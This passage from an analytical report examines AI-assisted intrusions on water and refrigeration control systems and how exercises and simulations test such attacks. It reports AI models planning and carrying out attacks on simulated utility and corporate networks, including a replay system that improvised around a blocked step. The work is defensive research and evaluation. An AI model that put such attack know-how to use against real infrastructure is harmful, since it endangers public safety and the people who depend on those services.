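The malware in Kaloudi and Li's scenario needed no command channel, but in the Mexican intrusion AI helped to build one, which went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. This fits how the attacker worked, because a model can only correct its tools after each failure if the results get back to it. Malware without a channel gives up that advantage. The use of a channel helps defenders somewhat, because it produces traffic they can look for, although AI also lets the attacker replace a blocked channel faster.

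The Monterrey intrusion also qualifies as "AI-massive", the framework's highest category, because Dragos found that AI was used in reconnaissance, exploitation and the command channel. It therefore gets the same label as the imaginary blackout, even though it never reached the utility's pumps.

### What stopped it

The gateway withstood the attack because its password was neither a factory default nor easy to guess. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* credits "decent password hygiene". Kaloudi and Li, by contrast, thought AI was the best defence against AI-based attacks.

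The attacker also gave up easily. Someone looking for data to steal had little reason to try a third round, but someone who wanted to cut off a city's water might have looked for an engineer who knew the password. The login page required only that password, so an attacker who stole it could have logged in. The case is therefore good evidence that strong passwords stop guessing, but it shows very little about how the utility would have fared against a more determined attacker.

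The intrusion also doesn't show that AI defences are useless, since there is no record of one being tried. It weakens the claim that AI works too fast for ordinary measures to be adequate. A login page can reject bad guesses just as well at a thousand an hour as at ten. Speed matters more for defences that need a person to respond. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) cites the intelligence company Recorded Future, which found that servers running AI attack tools change so often that a blocklist updated by hand is out of date within days. Recorded Future suggests letting software block these servers automatically, provided each action is narrow and easy to reverse.

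### Dragos's interest in the case

Dragos, which sells software that monitors industrial networks, concludes from the intrusion that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities also need to see and respond to what happens inside their control networks. This may be sound advice, but the case offers little support for it, because prevention worked and the attacker never reached the part of the network that such software would monitor. Gambit also had a commercial interest, and published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

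Dragos also promotes its report as documenting the first AI-assisted attack on an OT environment. In its technical account, however, Dragos describes an attempt, says it found no evidence of a breach, and says current AI models provide no novel capabilities specific to OT. It also had not seen autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in any of its investigations. These statements deserve more trust than the promotion, since a company that sells protection gains little by playing down the threat.

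Warnings from other organisations are not always independent evidence. WaterISAC used Dragos as its source when it warned American utilities, in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, that AI shortens the time between a break-in and possible effects on operations.

### How far one case goes

A single well-documented intrusion is enough to show that attackers have used AI to look for a way into a water utility's control network. It can also reveal a category missing from a threat framework, as this one did with the model's choice of target.

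This case can't show how often such attacks happen. Gambit found it because the evidence was publicly available, and a more careful attacker would have left less evidence. Kaspersky's summary for the second quarter of 2026 covers about forty incidents, but published incidents are too selective a sample for one in forty to be a meaningful rate.

Similar cases are also easy to miscount. Unit 42 discusses the Mexican breaches alongside a campaign from June 2026, so anyone adding up AI-assisted intrusions in the region has to check that they haven't counted the same attackers twice. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, an entry in a public collection of AI incidents, classes the event as an incident because of the data theft, so counting it as harm to a water supply would be a misreading.

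Better data on how often attacks occur exist for ordinary cybercrime. Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”* reports that researchers at Orange Cyberdefense identified about 7,500 cyber-extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, and that none of the incidents they analysed was fully automated by AI. But extortion gangs have different aims from someone trying to disable a plant.

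For the same reason, the Monterrey intrusion can't refute the smart-grid scenario. Kaloudi and Li imagined an attacker who wanted a blackout and prepared for one. A data thief's failure at a login page is almost no evidence of whether that attacker would succeed. To test the scenario against real events, researchers would need cases in which attackers had the means and the wish to cause physical damage. Several such attackers appeared later in 2026.

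### Later attacks

The August advisory, which concerns Siemens controllers, assesses that the attackers were studying their targets and developing the ability to disrupt them. In some cases they wrote data to controllers, which goes further than anything at Monterrey, but the advisory reports no physical effect. Its seven main recommendations, which include taking controllers off the internet and strengthening access controls, are all conventional.

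On the night of 11 October, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 shops in France. Food spoiled and at least 15 fires broke out, according to The Indian Express' *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe*. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Iran denies the accusation.

AI may have played a part in the refrigeration attacks. Recorded Future tracks a group that probably belongs to the same unit, and in October it found that servers likely to be the group's held software for using several AI models. Two years earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts linked to the group. But *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Recorded Future had not connected the servers to the attacks or established whether AI had any role in them.

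By early December 2026, there was solid evidence both of attackers using AI to prepare attacks on OT and of physical damage. But investigators had apparently not shown in any public case that AI helped cause the damage.

### Knowing how to break a plant

One explanation is that getting into a control system is easier than knowing what to do there. Help Net Security argues this by comparing Monterrey with two other attacks that became known in the same period.

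In May, attackers got into the refrigeration system of an Israeli food producer and changed the valve settings so that liquid refrigerant flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but knowing which valve positions will wreck a compressor requires an understanding of refrigeration. Kaspersky's researchers were surprised by how much the attackers knew about it.

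The other attack involved ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. It did no harm because an error in its target-recognition code made it delete itself. Help Net Security attributes the whole difference between the two outcomes to knowledge of the industrial process.

That goes too far, because only one of the three cases, the food plant, shows process knowledge making the difference. ZionSiphon's developers knew they wanted to raise the chlorine and the flow. They failed because they wrote bad code, and AI models are now very good at fixing bad code. The Monterrey attacker failed at a password, before any knowledge of pumps could have mattered.

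How much an attacker needs to know also depends on the equipment. Defrosting is a routine function, and an attacker who learned to misuse it on one model of controller could do the same at hundreds of shops. Water plants differ more in their tanks, pumps and chemical dosing, so an attacker would probably have to learn more about each one.

AI is making this knowledge easier to get. The security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on one make of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. Recreating a result is easier than finding it because the researchers know what they are looking for, but even if new research took AI a hundred times as much time and money, the saving would be large. An Israeli investigator also thought AI was helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration systems quickly.

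Knowledge of equipment is not enough for a working attack. The security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best produced workable plans in roughly 90% of attempts, but sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts their complete success rates at 17.9% to 31.9%. Kaloudi and Li also assumed some access in their scenario.

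The need for process knowledge therefore still seems to be a real barrier to destroying specialised equipment, but a weaker one than at the start of 2026, and not much of one where thousands of sites use the same exposed controller. Motive also matters, and Claroty's Sean Tufts told Sabin that geopolitics was doing more than AI to increase attacks on industrial systems.

An attacker who understands the process must still get past the people monitoring it. A separate attack on a French refrigeration supplier affected temperature controls at three sites of the national blood service, but alarms alerted the staff, who moved the blood before any of it spoiled. Other attackers have since targeted the alarms. Unit 42 reported on 30 November that hackers linked to Iran had tampered with the safety logic of controllers at American water and British energy sites, according to YAC News' *Iran-linked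 hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026). An alarm that runs on the same controller as the pump offers little protection if an attacker takes over that controller.

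## Running whole attack scenarios in exercises and simulations

In a written scenario, the author decides whether each step succeeds, but when people or AI models carry out the attack, steps can fail for reasons nobody anticipated. Help Net Security reports that in Booz Allen's test plant, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely.

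Defenders can also respond during an exercise, and observers can time both sides. In one Booz Allen run, a model was active in the plant's control zone just over 16 minutes after it got through the outer defences. A utility that takes half an hour to answer an alert would have responded too late, even if its defence mapping looked complete.

### Discussion, live exercise or automated run

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an attack to the people who would have to respond to it, and they explain what they would do. In a live exercise, a red team attacks a test bed while another team defends it. In an automated run, an AI model carries out the attack or plans it for a simulator to check, and the run is usually repeated many times.

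| Format | Who makes the attack happen | What organisers can measure | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | A facilitator, by describing it | Decisions, and whether people know their roles | Each technical step works as described |
| Live exercise | Human attackers | Detection, recovery and effects on equipment | The test bed resembles a real plant |
| Automated run | An AI model | Success rate, time and cost | Usually, that nobody responds |

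A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to discover that two managers each think the other has the authority to shut down the plant, though it can't show whether a firewall works. A consultant who runs tabletops for energy companies told Hurley, a writer for the trade publication IT Brew, about adding complications such as a chief information officer stuck in a lift or a natural disaster during the attack.

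Live exercises need much more equipment. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has infrastructure models, including a miniature hydropower dam. PNNL (2024) quotes a security analyst who had defended water treatment plants in two of its exercises. Her job was to protect the laboratory, but she expected attackers there to use many of the same techniques.

### Building a scenario from threat records

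Every exercise or simulation needs an attack scenario. Analysts traditionally write one from their own knowledge, but for industrial plants, which differ greatly, the result may be wrong or soon out of date, according to Alfagham's *Attack Scenario Generator for Industrial Control System* (2025), a doctoral thesis at Newcastle University.

Alfagham first built scenarios by hand, mapping past attacks with destructive malware, such as the one on the oil company Saudi Aramco, to an industrial version of the kill chain. Alfagham then automated the work in two ways. One method uses ATT&CK's industrial catalogue to predict the techniques, software and groups behind an attack. The other starts from the state of the target, including its network addresses, operating system and the privileges the attacker has already gained.

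In the state-based method, each technique has preconditions and postconditions. If *S* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, the attacker can use technique *a* only if

pre(*a*) ⊆ *S*

and afterwards the set becomes

*S*′ = *S* ∪ post(*a*).

For example, logging in to a pump controller requires a network path and a password, and it gives the attacker control of the pump. A generator that enforces these requirements can't produce a scenario in which the attacker logs in without having obtained a password. Threat records alone don't rule out impossible scenarios, because a technique that appears in many reports may be impossible at a particular plant.

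Alfagham combined the two methods in a tool that generates scenarios in seconds. The thesis reports high accuracy in predicting techniques, software and groups, but this does not measure whether the generated attacks would work. Alfagham also interviewed experts about the method, which is a reasonable way to find out whether analysts could use it. The state-based method uses a static description of the system, so it does not account for changes during an attack, such as a defender cutting the network path halfway through.

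In *CTI-CRS*, Bajraktari (2026) turned a threat record of TRITON, the 2017 attack on a safety system at a Saudi plant, into a working test bed. Bajraktari reconstructed the attack with the industrial kill chain, picked out the techniques that affected the design, and worked out what equipment the test bed needed. The thesis lists which components follow from a recorded technique and which follow only from the general context of the campaign, so readers can see how much the designer had to infer.

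Bajraktari then carried out the attack by hand. Its last step raised the pressure at which the safety system activates to 4,000 psi, above the simulated plant's hazardous limit of 3,100 psi. This shows that public records of the campaign contain enough detail to build an attack that runs from start to finish.

Bajraktari's simulation is weaker evidence about the original attack. The simulated attacker started with working login details, and a document on one workstation explained how to reach the industrial network. Because the real safety system was proprietary, Bajraktari also had to write a simulator to replace it. The real attackers failed at the safety system, when a mistake in their malware shut the plant down, so the simulator can't show whether they would have succeeded on another try.

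Language-model agents can also generate attacks without threat records. *AttackLLM* (2025) describes agents that search historical data from SWaT, the water-purification test bed, for combinations of sensors and actuators (such as pumps and valves) that an attacker could manipulate to disrupt the process. This could reveal attacks that nobody has tried, but someone would still have to work out how the attacker reached the equipment.

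### Replaying an attack against new defences

After an attack, defenders often receive only a written account of it. To test whether a new defence would stop the attack, someone has to rebuild the attack, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes ALOHA, a system based on Claude that automates most of this work. A defender describes the attack in plain English, and ALOHA uses MITRE's attack-emulation software to rebuild it and run it against the target in an isolated environment. The defenders then strengthen their protections, and ALOHA attacks again.

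PNNL tested ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant that it manages for CISA. PNNL reports that defending the plant against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, when just reconstructing such an attack would normally take weeks. In Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, however, the three hours cover only the reconstruction, and the comparison with weeks is PNNL's estimate.

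Anthropic's version seems more likely to be right. Either way, the figure measures speed. A utility would probably care more about how many attack steps the plant's defences stopped before and after the changes, which neither organisation reports. The test used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, so a current model would presumably do better.

In one run, a prepared tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude used another known method instead. Loc Truong, who leads the project, told SIGNAL Media in *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that ALOHA had done something the team had not planned but still reached the objective.

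A model replaying a recorded attack may improvise when a step is blocked. This is realistic, since human attackers improvise too, but it complicates the test. If a new defence blocks step 40 and the model finds a way round it, defenders who look only at the outcome may conclude that the defence failed, even though it stopped the recorded step. They need a log that separates the recorded steps from the model's substitutions.

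Threat records also contain mistakes. PNNL's researchers told SIGNAL Media that the English translation of a leaked 30-to-40-page manual for ransomware attacks included wrong commands, and that defenders can use such errors to recognise the attacking group. Silently correcting them in a replay would therefore make it easier to run but less like the real attacker. The researchers also said that building working versions of the manual's techniques once took a person 20 to 30 days but takes ALOHA about an hour.

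### Ten models and 2,520 attack plans

In the Frenos study, ten AI models planned attacks on water and power systems across 16,980 tests. According to Yeni Şafak, these were 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. More than four-fifths of the tests therefore involved only one decision.

Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that, for the complete plans, the researchers gave each model information about the target, the access it already had, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to link the actions in a workable order, and the researchers used a simulation to check whether the plan would reach the goal.

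| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Yeniçağ gave a range of 17.9% to 31.9% for the best three models, but according to this fuller account, that range is for the other three frontier models.

The third-best model scored far higher than the fourth. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones planned badly, were older or refused some of the requests. Open-weight models may not score this low for long. In cyber tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, one open-weight model was only four to seven months behind the frontier.

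A low success rate can also be misleading when an attacker is able to try again. If a model succeeds in 31.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one working plan in five attempts is

1 − 0.681<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.85.

In practice the chance is probably lower, because a model that overlooks a step once may well overlook it again. The attacker also has to recognise which of the five plans works. Frenos had a simulator for this, but someone attacking a real utility might have to find out by trying the plans, and a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

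In Alfagham's terms, the plans that skipped steps or assumed access used techniques whose preconditions were not met. This is a serious error, since the Monterrey intruder failed for lack of one password.

A written walkthrough can have the same weakness without anyone noticing. A simulator that kept track of access would have rejected the phishing step in Kaloudi and Li's smart-grid scenario, because data collectors do not receive email. An author can roughly check for this on paper by writing beside each step what access it needs and which earlier step supplied it.

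Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, builds this kind of check into its scenarios, with attack trees that record the preconditions and dependencies of each step. But a simulator can only check the conditions its designers included. If they forgot the float switch on the water tank, a plan to overfill the tank would pass.

Frenos sells simulated penetration testing of industrial networks, according to its press release (Frenos, 2026), so it benefits commercially if utilities believe that AI can plan attacks and that simulation is a good way to study them. But it stressed that the study does not show models finding real targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

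### Automated runs with nobody defending

AISI has gone beyond planning and had models carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing budget improved performance by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. A failed run is therefore evidence only about a particular model with a particular budget.

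In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated company's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

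The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. Suppose, with an invented figure, that defenders had a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the attack in each hour. The chance of finishing a median-length run would be

0.9<sup>15.4</sup> ≈ 0.20 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and

0.9<sup>42.6</sup> ≈ 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

Both models score perfectly against an undefended network, but with defenders present, the faster one would succeed more than fifteen times as often. An attack lasting 16 minutes, like the one in Booz Allen's plant, would succeed about 97% of the time. However, InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models in that run had to wait for a person's approval before exploiting a flaw or moving equipment.

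The Zero Energy runs also exposed a mistake in the scenario. The designers expected the model to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let it reach protected services without doing so. A written scenario could easily contain a similar mistake, but it would be hard to find because the imaginary attacker never tries another way in.

Earlier tests on networks rebuilt from real attacks also left out the defenders. In 2025 research described by Anthropic, five of six models at least partly reproduced the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The simulated network had no active defences, which made it easier to compromise.

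### Exercises with human defenders

About 1,800 people from 34 countries took part in NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, a seven-day exercise in which each country adapted NATO's storylines to a digital version of its own systems. The Irish Times (2026) describes a map that showed which countries' virtual power grids the red team had disabled. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of its grid for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes, and the other kept control throughout. The defenders included 18 people from ESB, the Irish electricity company.

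The map showed whether the simulated grid was running and how long a team took to restore it. For a utility, these results are much more useful than a count of alerts. But the recovery time comes from an Irish officer's recollection, and restoring a simulated grid doesn't involve sending engineers to a substation.

A lead planner said the exercise also used no AI, partly because of security and ethical concerns. In the same week, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber warned that AI could cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it to hours or minutes. A team that recovers quickly from a human red team's attacks may not do as well against attackers who move that fast.

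Locked Shields, another NATO exercise in 2026, used physical equipment. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes the plan for 16 teams to defend a working power-generation system with nearly 70 industrial devices, built by the security training organisation SANS. The teams' main task was to keep the power on. This is a better test than counting blocked attacks, because a team could block every attack by disconnecting the plant.

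The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a simulated crisis for American lawmakers and their staff. In the scenario, as summarised in SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*, China holds a military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, and suspected Chinese cyberattacks then hit American ports, freight railways and airports. The attackers use AI to steal login details and interfere with logistics, and target AI systems with prompt injection. Participants had to decide which networks to defend first, how to work with private operators and how much risk of escalation to accept.

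There is no obvious way to score such decisions. The exercise could show lawmakers where they disagreed or lacked information, but not whether the attacks would work, because the scenario assumed they would.

A tabletop can still produce a definite result if the organisers decide in advance what to look for. Without a clear plan, one specialist told Hurley, people end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". A different specialist, Howard Foard, who runs exercises for Booz Allen and held one on AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, gave Hurley the example of a technical team whose measurable objective is to follow the documented procedures and note every improvised action. Each improvisation may point to a gap in the organisation's playbook.

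### Testing the framework in the same exercise

A team can do well in any of these exercises without having heard of the kill chain. The result depends on whether someone reads the alert, has the authority to act and knows how to restart the plant. A good result is therefore evidence about the team and its procedures. It supports a threat framework only if the framework influenced what the team did.

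Organisers could test the framework's categories at little extra cost by having the red team log each step. Two people who don't know how the exercise ended would then code the log separately. An invented log from the imaginary water plant, coded with the kill chain, might look like this:

| Minute | Red team's step | First coder | Second coder | Defenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Logs in with a stolen password | Delivery | Exploitation | None |
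| 12 | Copies past sensor readings | Reconnaissance | Actions on objectives | An analyst reads the alert at minute 30 |
| 35 | Reports a false tank level | Actions on objectives | Actions on objectives | An operator checks the tank and stops the pump at minute 41 |

The defenders succeeded in keeping the tank from overflowing, but the framework did badly because the coders agreed on only one step in three. A real log would have many more steps, enough to calculate kappa and to list any that neither coder could match to the framework.

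It is harder to find out whether a framework makes defenders better. Organisers could train half the teams with the framework, give the others equally long training without it, and have the same red team attack them all. With 16 teams, as at Locked Shields, each group would have eight. If every team had a 50% chance of keeping the power on regardless of training, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least two more teams succeeded in the framework group than in the other group.

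Recording how many minutes each team took to detect the attack and restore power would give more information than a pass or fail. Organisers could also repeat the exercise with new teams. A system like ALOHA could make this cheaper by launching the same attack each time, but the organisers would have to limit how much it could vary the attack, or the teams would soon face different ones.
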